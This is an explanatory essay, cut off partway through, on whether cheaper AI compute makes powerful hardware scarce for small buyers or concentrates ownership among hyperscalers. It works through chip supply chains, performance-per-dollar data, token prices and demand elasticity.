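# Whether cheaper computing power makes powerful hardware scarce or concentrates it among large buyers

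## What computing power is, who buys it, and the argument in question

Computing power, or compute, is the number of operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a machine can carry out per second. The cost of an operation has fallen for decades, and for most of that time this put better machines within reach of more people. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, however, a small number of companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on hardware for artificial intelligence. Some observers now expect operations to keep getting cheaper while good machines become expensive for ordinary people and most capacity ends up in data centres owned by a few firms. Their argument rests on separate claims about prices, demand, factories and ownership.

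### Chips, memory and wafers

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. An AI chip is a chip for the arithmetic of AI, which consists largely of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that a processor can do at the same time. Some AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as those of the American company Nvidia. As Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made*, engineers first built GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires similar arithmetic. Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) almost entirely for the operations of AI models.

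A processor needs memory to supply it with data. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data that a device is currently working on, and almost every phone, laptop, games console and server contains some. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked and connected vertically through the silicon, so that data reaches the processor much faster. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has six HBM stacks around a single processor, although only five are active in most versions. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

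Factories make both processors and memory on wafers, thin discs of silicon typically 300 millimetres across. Machines deposit a layer of material, print a pattern on it with ultraviolet light, and etch part of it away, going through hundreds of such steps until the circuits are complete. The factory processes each wafer whole and another plant later cuts it into chips, so the industry measures a factory's capacity in wafers per month.

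### Who makes the hardware and who uses it

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei design most AI chips. A leading design takes a year or longer. Most designers own no chip factory, and nearly all send their designs to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

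The largest customers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that together they own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. All except Meta are also cloud companies, meaning they rent out some of their machines. Smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

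Many of the best-known AI companies rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models, but they own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind, another frontier developer, belongs to a company that owns an enormous stock of chips, but it must share them with Google's cloud customers and the rest of Google. Companies can also change roles quickly. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, which had built the Colossus data centres in Memphis for its own models, agreed to rent all of the first one to its competitor Anthropic.

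Ownership and use therefore need to be treated separately, and in both cases one party's gain leaves less for others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts computing hardware with data sets and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are published. A chip has a finite throughput, so the capacity one user occupies is unavailable to anyone else. To run anything on an AI chip, a person must either possess it or rent it from whoever does, and the possessor can generally keep others out.

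### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

One chip can do several times the work of another, so Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* converts every model into H100-equivalents instead of simply counting chips. It uses the H100 as the unit largely for convenience, because that chip was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. (Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely because it allows faster arithmetic.) The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

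Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip designers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which together can perform roughly 4 × 10²² operations per second. Not all of them were running, because new chips wait to be installed. About 16 million were in operation if the wait is three months, and 12 million if it is six. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. One million would let a developer carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that roughly 20 million physical AI chips had shipped by late 2025. The two totals match only because the average chip was about as powerful as an H100.

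These are estimates, since chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals mostly span a factor of about two. H100-equivalents also measure what a chip can do on paper, while a real chip often waits for data from memory or from other chips. The difference can be large. Epoch AI reports on its *AI chips* page that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while the count of 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents are therefore better for comparing how much computing power each holder has than for judging what the holder can do with it.

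### Different products, common factories

Data-centre AI chips and consumer hardware serve different buyers. The H100, a data-centre GPU, cost about $34,000 at its release, and current AI chips draw around 1,000 watts each, as much as a microwave oven running continuously. Firms install them by the thousand, with fast connections between them, in buildings that supply the power and cooling. Consumer hardware (phones, computers, consoles and gaming graphics cards) has to be affordable for individuals and work in a pocket or on a desk. Consumer graphics cards have common origins with data-centre GPUs, but many remain optimised for drawing images. Some phones also contain processors for running AI models, though Sastry and colleagues do not expect such devices to be suited to the most powerful models, which need many chips with fast links between them.

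Consumer devices and AI servers depend on some of the same manufacturers. TSMC makes smartphone processors as well as AI chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply memory for phones, cars and consoles as well as for AI servers. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, explains that when a memory maker uses a wafer for the HBM in an Nvidia GPU, it can't use that wafer for a mid-range phone's memory or a laptop's storage. Households and hyperscalers can therefore compete for factory capacity even when they buy different machines.

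### Why cheaper compute might spread

The hope that cheaper computing will spread widely is about as old as the modern chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, argued that the cost of each component would fall as manufacturers put more of them on a chip, and that this would bring electronics into many new areas. He predicted "home computers", or at least "terminals connected to a central computer", in an article that the National Academies reprinted in *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The second possibility is close to what people now call the cloud.

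A more exact version, for AI, comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training a model, the process in which the model learns from data. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time because chips do more computation per dollar and algorithms need less computation for the same result. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given sum also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

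Optimists rely on the access effect. If the price of any fixed capability keeps falling, small firms and later households can afford what only rich companies once could. The same reasoning applies to devices, and phones have followed this pattern. According to IDC, manufacturers brought the features of their flagship models to affordable ones for about a decade.

Under the performance effect, a billion dollars also buys more computing power each year, so large investors stay ahead and reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. They lose that advantage only where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can add almost nothing there. In this model, small buyers can trail the leaders indefinitely and still be better off every year.

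Pilz and colleagues derive these results for a case where every actor has equal access to the improvements. The opposing argument is that small buyers do not have equal access.

### The opposing argument

The popular form of the argument is a forecast about home computers. *You May Not Actually Own Your Next Computer*, an article on the technology site BGR, discusses Jeff Bezos's suggestion that people might one day rent their computing power from the cloud. It argues that AI data centres are buying up the available memory chips, which makes physical computers more expensive and renting look more attractive. The full argument has four premises and two conclusions.

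1. A unit of compute gets cheaper.
2. Large buyers respond by wanting much more of it.
3. Their hardware and consumers' hardware draw on the same supply, which grows slowly.
4. Large buyers win the contest for that supply.

**Conclusion A:** powerful hardware becomes scarce for small buyers, who pay more, wait longer or settle for weaker machines.

**Conclusion B:** ownership of compute concentrates in the hands of the large buyers.

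The optimist also accepts premise 1, so the dispute begins with premise 2, where "much more" has a fairly exact meaning. Demand for operations must grow by a larger factor than the number of operations each wafer provides. Suppose a new design doubles the operations per wafer. If data-centre owners then want twice as many operations, they need the same number of wafers as before, and other buyers are unaffected. If they want five times as many, they need two and a half times the wafers. The word "respond" also makes this a causal claim. Data-centre owners might want more chips simply because AI products have become more valuable. In that case consumers could still go short, but cheaper compute would not be the reason.

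Premise 3 claims that data centres and consumers share a supply and that this supply is slow to grow. Either claim could be false without the other. If manufacturers could build factories in a few months, they would meet extra demand from data centres by making more wafers, without reducing the supply for consumers. Sastry and colleagues describe a supply chain with high barriers to entry, where output is hard to increase quickly. But they are writing about advanced AI chips, and the argument requires the same to be true of the ordinary memory in a phone.

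In premise 4, a large buyer may secure supply by outbidding everyone else. It may also do so without paying the highest price, because suppliers often favour customers with big orders and long contracts. Economists call this rationing, which means allocating a good by something other than price. The premise divides buyers by size, rather than into data centres and consumers. Apple, for example, sells to consumers but buys memory on a huge scale, under agreements that IDC expects to secure its supply one to two years ahead.

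### How the two conclusions come apart

Conclusion A depends on all four premises, while Conclusion B requires much less. If large buyers purchase computing power faster than everyone else, their share of the total rises, even if factories keep up with demand and there is no shortage. Either conclusion can be true without the other, because A is about what a small buyer can get for the money and B is about shares of the total.

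Past shortages of memory chips, which have a long history of boom and bust, show that hardware can be scarce without being concentrated among large buyers. According to IDC, phones and personal computers drove memory chip production for decades. In those years, demand could exceed what factories could produce without any purchases by hyperscalers. When it did, a small computer assembler had to pay more for DRAM, but the chips went into devices with many different owners.

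The reverse happened in early 2024, when ownership of AI compute was already concentrated but ordinary buyers' phones kept improving. The five largest hyperscalers held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute, on Epoch AI's estimate, while phone makers were still passing flagship features down to cheaper models. IDC saw that trend reversing only with the memory shortage of late 2025. This example covers consumers and doesn't show what a small firm had to pay in 2024 for its own AI chips.

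Even if conclusion B is true, whether anyone should mind is a question of value that ownership figures cannot answer. OpenAI became one of the largest users of compute in the world while owning hardly any, which may reassure someone who cares about use. Someone who cares about control will reply that the companies renting chips to OpenAI could, contracts aside, switch them off. The two may disagree about whether depending on rented chips is a problem, and about whether that problem belongs to economics or to government.

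## What has become cheaper: operations, devices or results

The argument's first premise is that a unit of compute gets cheaper, but people mean different things by the unit. It can be one operation, one machine, or one result, meaning a task done to a given standard. Leaving aside electricity, buildings and other costs, two simple equations connect the three prices:

price of a machine = price of an operation × operations the machine can do in its life

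price of a result = price of an operation × operations the result takes

A machine can cost more even as each operation becomes cheaper, because its makers may add capacity faster than the price per operation falls. A result can become cheaper even if operations do not, because better software needs fewer of them. Between 2023 and 2025, the price of an operation and the price of a leading AI chip moved in opposite directions.

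### Operations

In August 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how much computing power buyers of AI chips get for a dollar. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, its researchers took the combined performance of the chips sold and divided it by the total spending on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chip models. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a trillion 16-bit operations count as much as two trillion 8-bit ones. The H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second equal about 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations per second. At $26,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for 2025, the H100 provides roughly 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. Because the formula divides one total by another, a chip that buyers spend a lot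 on affects the result much more than one that few people buy.

On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. The fitted growth rate is about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 36 to 66 per cent, so performance per dollar doubles about every 1.7 years. However, it grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year.

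The jump came when buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, gives each chip's performance per dollar in its latest quarter of sales, where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1, and its share of spending.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Share of spending, early 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
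|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 0.32 | 8% | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 72% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 0% | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | under 1% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 0% | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 20% | 15% |

The H100's performance per dollar rose only from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years, so a firm that kept buying H100s got about 25 per cent more for its money, while the average dollar spent on AI chips came to buy two and a half times as much. Most of the improvement therefore went to buyers who could get the newest chips.

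Several of Epoch AI's assumptions could distort the result. Its figures, like H100-equivalents, are based on peak performance. It also assigns each chip a single representative price and holds that price constant over time for every model except the H100 and H200, although actual prices vary by customer, order size and date. A firm buying eight chips probably pays more for each than a firm buying eighty thousand, and the 49 per cent figure does not measure that difference.

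Google's and Amazon's chips pose another problem because neither company sold them to outsiders during the period. Epoch AI instead uses what the companies paid their manufacturing partners. That is a fair measure of Google's own cost, apart from design, but it understates what an outside buyer would pay, which would include Google's margin. This affects the level of performance per dollar more than the trend. For the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists individually, performance per dollar rose about 2.8 times between the first and last quarters, slightly more than the 2.5 times for all chips. Google's low cost still matters for concentration, because a dollar it spends on its own TPU v6e buys about two and a half times the peak performance of a dollar spent on a GB300, and small buyers cannot get chips on those terms.

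Longer records suggest that this pace is ordinary. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses the purchase price of AI GPUs in constant dollars and only their speed on 32-bit numbers, so it leaves out the gain from less precise arithmetic, which Pilz and colleagues put at up to a factor of ten. Pilz and colleagues also cite an estimate that the performance per dollar of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years, or grew 41 per cent a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports a comparison by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, in which the price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year from 1940 to 2001. These records cover very different machines, so they agree only roughly. They give no sign that the AI boom had stopped operations from getting cheaper by the end of 2025, but they cannot show whether this continued in 2026,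 when memory, devices and chip rental all became more expensive.

### Devices

Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the P100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2016. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, performance per dollar grew by an average of 49 per cent a year, the same rate as in the quarterly study. Performance per chip grew faster, by about 80 per cent a year, so the price of a chip rose by about 21 per cent a year.

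Suppose, to take round numbers in the same proportions, that the old chip costs $10,000 and does one unit of work, while the new one costs $55,000 and does 200. A cloud company has $55 million to spend and a university laboratory has $40,000. With old chips, the company gets 5,500 units and the laboratory gets four. With new chips, the company can buy a thousand and get 200,000 units, about 36 times as many for the same money. The laboratory can't afford one. It can keep buying old chips, if anyone still makes them, but it gets the same four units and pays as much per operation as before.

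The laboratory is held back by the size of the smallest purchase. With $55,000 instead of $40,000, it would go from five units to 200 and do slightly better, in proportion, than the cloud company. An old chip is still as useful as ever for the same calculations as in 2016, but if the laboratory's work now requires a model that fits only on new hardware, the smallest useful machine has become five and a half times as expensive.

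Small buyers can get round the barrier by sharing a machine, buying used chips or renting. Over four years of continuous running, a $55,000 chip costs about $1.57 an hour. At that rate, the laboratory's $40,000 would pay for nearly three years on one new chip. A real rental price must also cover the building, the electricity and the owner's profit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, leaving 40 per cent for everything else. Even so, renting can give the laboratory most of the benefit of cheaper operations. But the machine then belongs to someone else, so renting eases one of the argument's conclusions, scarcity for small buyers, while adding to the other, concentrated ownership.

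### Results

Most people who use computing want a result, such as a corrected program or a summarised contract, rather than the operations that produce it. Companies often buy such results from an AI developer that charges per million tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. To compare prices over time, researchers need to hold the quality of the work constant, and most do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

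An early study by Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token among models that reached a given score. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 per cent and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Depending on the test and the score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

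The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of an answer, though, because many newer models write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before they reply. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out what it cost to run an entire benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated

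log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where the logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, because gains are harder to make there. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the cost of a fixed score changes. On GPQA Diamond the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, they had only 13 data points and an estimate of 4.7-fold, and the interval was wide enough to include no improvement at all.

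Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30 per cent a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much. To remove the effect of developers cutting their profit margins, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so competition should keep prices close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, the cost for those models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 3.2, which they attribute to better algorithms. In terms of the second equation above, most of the fall came from using fewer operations per result.

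In the same data, running whichever model held the best score became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how this can happen while prices fall. If inference, the running of a finished model, becomes ten times cheaper but a one per cent improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best available result costs ten times as much. They warn that access to the best models may therefore narrow to users and organisations with large budgets. They based this trend on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, so the range of 3 to 18 is rough.

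Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that inference costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks, and that the leading models still cost about 3 per cent of what a human would for tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time. This may well be right about work in general, but it can't explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because their test questions stayed the same and only the scores improved. In both cases, a customer who always wants the best model has to spend more, whatever happens to the price of last year's best.

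Emberson and Roodman's 2026 report for Epoch AI, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Pplware, they used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and counted the tokens each model used. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by an average of 66 per cent a quarter, and slowed to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. This may be because the first developer to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up, though the report doesn't test this explanation.

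Only a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears would save that much. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real users don't behave this way, and that developers may train models specifically for the tests. Their estimate therefore reflects the best price on the market, which can differ greatly from what users typically pay.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a more typical price, based on 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 text and coding models. Zhu combined the models' scores on many benchmarks into one measure of capability and estimated what a model of constant capability would have cost in each month. Between January 2025 and July 2026 this price fell by about 40 per cent a year per token, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The prices of individual models fell by only 7 per cent a year, because developers rarely cut the price of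 an existing model and instead released better ones at similar prices. The decline came in steps when such models appeared, and there was no clear decline from January to July 2026. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that models might have seen during training, the estimated decline shrank to about 29 per cent a year, with an interval that included a price increase.

Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, which is closest to what a customer wants to know. Zhu multiplied each model's listed price by the number of tokens it writes to finish a fixed set of tests. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, included a result, but the November revision withdrew it because every estimate was compatible with either a fall or a rise in price. The token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had always used the same number.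 The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu's findings therefore neither contradict the 13-fold figure nor confirm it for ordinary customers.

Large customers often pay less than the list price, so actual bills are a further check. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, on what American businesses paid per million tokens. The average fell 41 per cent, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Some of the fall came from businesses choosing different models, as the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53 to 45 per cent between early August and September. Developers also made some large price cuts. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that GPT-5.6 Luna would cost 80 per cent less,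 and attributed the reduction to greater efficiency. However, the Ramp figures are prices per token, and at these average prices a firm that used twice as many tokens per job in September as in March would pay more for each job.

### The price that the first premise needs

The argument depends on the price of an operation falling, and its second premise compares the demand for operations with the number each wafer provides. Measured by the price of an operation, the first premise was true up to the end of 2025, at least for buyers who could afford the newest chips. But that price doesn't exactly track the number of operations per wafer. If Nvidia halved its profit margin, operations would become cheaper, but each wafer would provide no more of them. A larger chip might do more operations but also use more silicon.

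The premise that computing power has become cheaper would be false for leading AI chips if it referred to the price of a machine, since that price has gone up. The increase is part of the argument's conclusion, because a higher price for the smallest useful machine is one way powerful hardware becomes scarce for small buyers. The price can also rise without any competition for wafers, because Nvidia's best customers prefer bigger chips.

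The optimists' best evidence is that the price of a fixed result has fallen, and some older models can now run on home machines. But most of the saving comes from software, which fits poorly with the premise that computing power itself has become cheaper. If better algorithms cut the operations per result to a third in a year, data centres would need more operations only if customers asked for more than three times as many results, or for much harder ones.

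## Whether falling cost raises total demand for computing

The second premise, that large buyers respond to cheaper compute by wanting much more of it, comes from an argument about coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons expected people to burn more coal as steam engines got more work out of each ton, since cheaper steam power would attract new uses. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (Sharma, 2024) quotes his rule that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

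The rebound effect is the extra use that follows a fall in cost. Suppose a new engine needs half as much coal for the same work. If factories then do 50 per cent more work, they burn a quarter less coal than before, so the rebound cancels half of the saving. If they do three times as much work, they burn 50 per cent more coal. The Jevons paradox is this second outcome, where total use of the resource rises. For hardware, operations correspond to the engine's work and wafers to the coal, although most writers on computing compare coal to electricity instead.

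### More compute and more money

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Total spending *S* is the price *p* times the quantity *Q*, and it changes with the price as follows:

d*S*/d*p* = *Q* × (1 − ε)

A price cut saves money on everything the buyer was already buying and adds spending on whatever the buyer now buys in addition. If ε is above 1, the addition outweighs the saving and total spending rises. With a constant elasticity, a price that falls by a factor of *k* multiplies the quantity by *k* to the power ε and spending by *k* to the power ε − 1. For a price that halves:

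| Elasticity | Compute bought | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. When the price falls, the amount of compute bought rises if elasticity is above zero, as it is for almost everything people buy, but total spending rises only if elasticity is above 1. Even *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Jevons paradox in its introduction as a fall in price that increases the quantity demanded, though its formal definition requires total spending to increase.

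The hardware argument is about demand for wafers, which can follow either spending on computing or the amount of computing bought. If operations get cheaper because each wafer provides more of them, and the price of a wafer's worth of chips stays the same, data centres use more wafers only when they spend more money, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 1. If operations get cheaper only because Nvidia cuts its margin, any increase in computing bought requires more wafers.

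### Chip purchases from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips, which underlie its figures for performance per dollar, can be added up by year. In constant 2025 dollars, buyers spent $38.9 billion in 2023, $120.3 billion in 2024 and $196.0 billion in 2025. The growth in compute bought is the growth in spending times the growth in performance per dollar. If price were the only thing that changed, the elasticity would be

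ε = ln(growth in compute bought) ÷ ln(growth in performance per dollar)

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | × 3.10 | × 1.63 |
| Performance per dollar | × 1.23 | × 1.91 |
| Compute bought | × 3.81 | × 3.11 |
| Implied elasticity | 6.5 | 1.75 |

Spending grew fastest in the year when performance per dollar improved least, and the pattern is more pronounced over shorter periods. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, spending rose about sevenfold while performance per dollar rose about 6 per cent, which implies an elasticity of 33. From then until the end of 2025, the implied elasticity is 1.9.

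An elasticity describes how much more the same buyers, with the same uses and the same money, would buy at a lower price, so it should not drop from 33 to 1.9 within three years. Demand itself probably changed. After ChatGPT, models improved, firms found new uses for them and investors became willing to pay for far more chips, all of which would have raised purchases even at an unchanged price. If the true elasticity had been 1.75 throughout, the 23 per cent improvement shown in the table for 2024 would have raised spending by about 17 per cent, from $39 billion to $45 billion, leaving the other $75 billion of the increase to be explained by something else. The 1.75 figure is not a safe estimate for 2025 either, because the same changes were presumably still raising demand. If they accounted for the whole 63 per cent rise in spending that year, the elasticity was exactly 1 and cheaper operations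 added nothing to total spending.

The calculation has two further weaknesses. Average performance per dollar depends on which chips buyers choose, so it is partly a result of demand rather than an independent price. The quantities also measure purchases, not demand, so if buyers wanted more chips in 2023 than Nvidia could deliver, part of the growth in 2024 was supply catching up with earlier orders.

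The figures settle part of the second premise. Buyers of AI chips acquired about 12 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2023, while a dollar bought only 2.3 times as much, so purchases grew much faster than cost fell. The figures do not show whether the lower cost caused this growth or whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

### Attempts to measure the response

Many writers assume that demand for AI is elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), for example, a paper on blockchains whose computers do useful calculations, proves the link between elasticity and spending, but assumes that the elasticity for AI is above 1 because lower prices make new applications worthwhile.

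Demirer and colleagues estimated how demand responds to price for tokens rather than chips. They used 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of AI models, to estimate how the number of tokens processed by each company running a model varied with its price. Several companies there often run the same open-weight model at different prices, which allows comparisons between companies offering the same quality of model. A simple comparison across models gave an elasticity of 0.55, but better models cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. After allowing for differences between models, they got 1.08. When they compared only companies running the same model on the same day, and allowed for each company's lasting advantages, they got 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could easily be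 above or below 1.

The response to price is probably lower for the market as a whole. When one company cuts its price by one per cent and gains 1.1 per cent more tokens, it may take many of them from competitors running the same model, which adds nothing to total use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run. Part of the response they measured may not come from customers, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper companies. The prices are also list prices, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) points out that data collected in this way cannot distinguish them from what customers paid.

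Demand could still respond strongly to price over several years. Demirer and colleagues note that firms take time to decide whether and how to use AI, so use may respond little to daily price changes but a great deal to a steady decline. Token use on OpenRouter grew enormously in 2025, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept switching to better models at similar prices. The price of a given level of ability was falling fast, however, so the growth may have been a response to that price rather than to the price per token.

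### A model in which cheaper tokens lead to bigger tasks

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, offer a reason why the long-run response might be large. In their theoretical model, a few AI companies sell tokens to many developers, who use them to build products such as coding assistants. Each developer decides how many people to employ and how complex to make its product, meaning how many steps of reasoning it goes through, how much text it keeps in memory and how many outside tools it uses. A developer's output is

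*Y* = *O* × [*K* × *h*(*d*)]^ψ × *L*^(1−ψ)

where *O* is the developer's own software and expertise, *K* the ability of the AI model, *L* labour and *d* complexity. The function *h*(*d*) rises with complexity, but by less and less. The number of tokens per unit of output, τ(*d*) = 1 + ξ*d*, rises in a straight line. Developers maximise profit and take the price of tokens as given. When tokens are expensive, they do best with a single question and answer. As the price falls, extra reasoning steps begin to pay for themselves, so each unit of output uses more tokens.

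The elasticity of demand for tokens then has two parts:

ε = ε*ʸ* + ε*ᵗ* × ε*ᵈ*

When tokens become 1 per cent cheaper, output rises by ε*ʸ* per cent and complexity by ε*ᵈ* per cent. Each 1 per cent of added complexity raises tokens per unit of output by ε*ᵗ* per cent. Spending on tokens therefore rises if ε*ʸ* + ε*ᵗ*ε*ᵈ* exceeds 1. In Zhang and Zhang's simulations, a product with a complexity of 5 uses ten times as many tokens as the simplest one, which makes ε*ᵗ* 0.9. If ε*ʸ* is 0.5, spending on that product rises only if complexity rises by more than 0.56 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. For a product with a tenth of that complexity, ε*ᵗ* is 0.47 and complexity has to rise by more than 1.06 per cent. Cheaper tokens are therefore more likely to raise spending among developers who already build complicated agents than among those who run simple chatbots.

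The central proposition is that spending rises if complexity responds strongly enough, which is equivalent to the earlier condition that ε is above 1. This identifies a way demand could be elastic, but the strength of the response is an assumption.

Zhang and Zhang simulated a market of four AI companies and 50 developers and halved the price of tokens. The developers' products gained 45 per cent more reasoning depth, 38 per cent more memory and 25 per cent more use of tools, and the elasticity came out at 1.42. This figure reflects the parameters Zhang and Zhang chose, not the behaviour of real customers, and it can be read in two ways. Zhang and Zhang call it an arc elasticity, which usually means that both percentage changes are relative to the midpoint between old and new values. Developers would then spend about 40 per cent more than before, which fits Zhang and Zhang's statement that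 the industry's revenue rises. If the figure instead means that tokens rose by 1.42 times 50 per cent, or 71 per cent, spending would fall by about 15 per cent.

Real tasks have become bigger, as the model predicts. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that the average request grew from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 after early 2024, while the average answer grew from about 150 to 400. Programming drove most of the growth in requests, and its share of all tokens rose from about 11 per cent in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Zhang and Zhang have this kind of use in mind. But the average price of a token barely changed in 2025, so developers seem at least as likely to have moved to it because models became good enough to work on large programs as because of cost.

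### Whether demand has a ceiling

The developers Zhang and Zhang describe stop adding complexity once the extra tokens cost more than they earn. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that models that reason step by step have "no natural saturation point". They note that a rebound requires both efficiency gains and elastic demand, and that demand for earlier kinds of computing eventually became less elastic because markets matured and people had limited attention for searches or videos.

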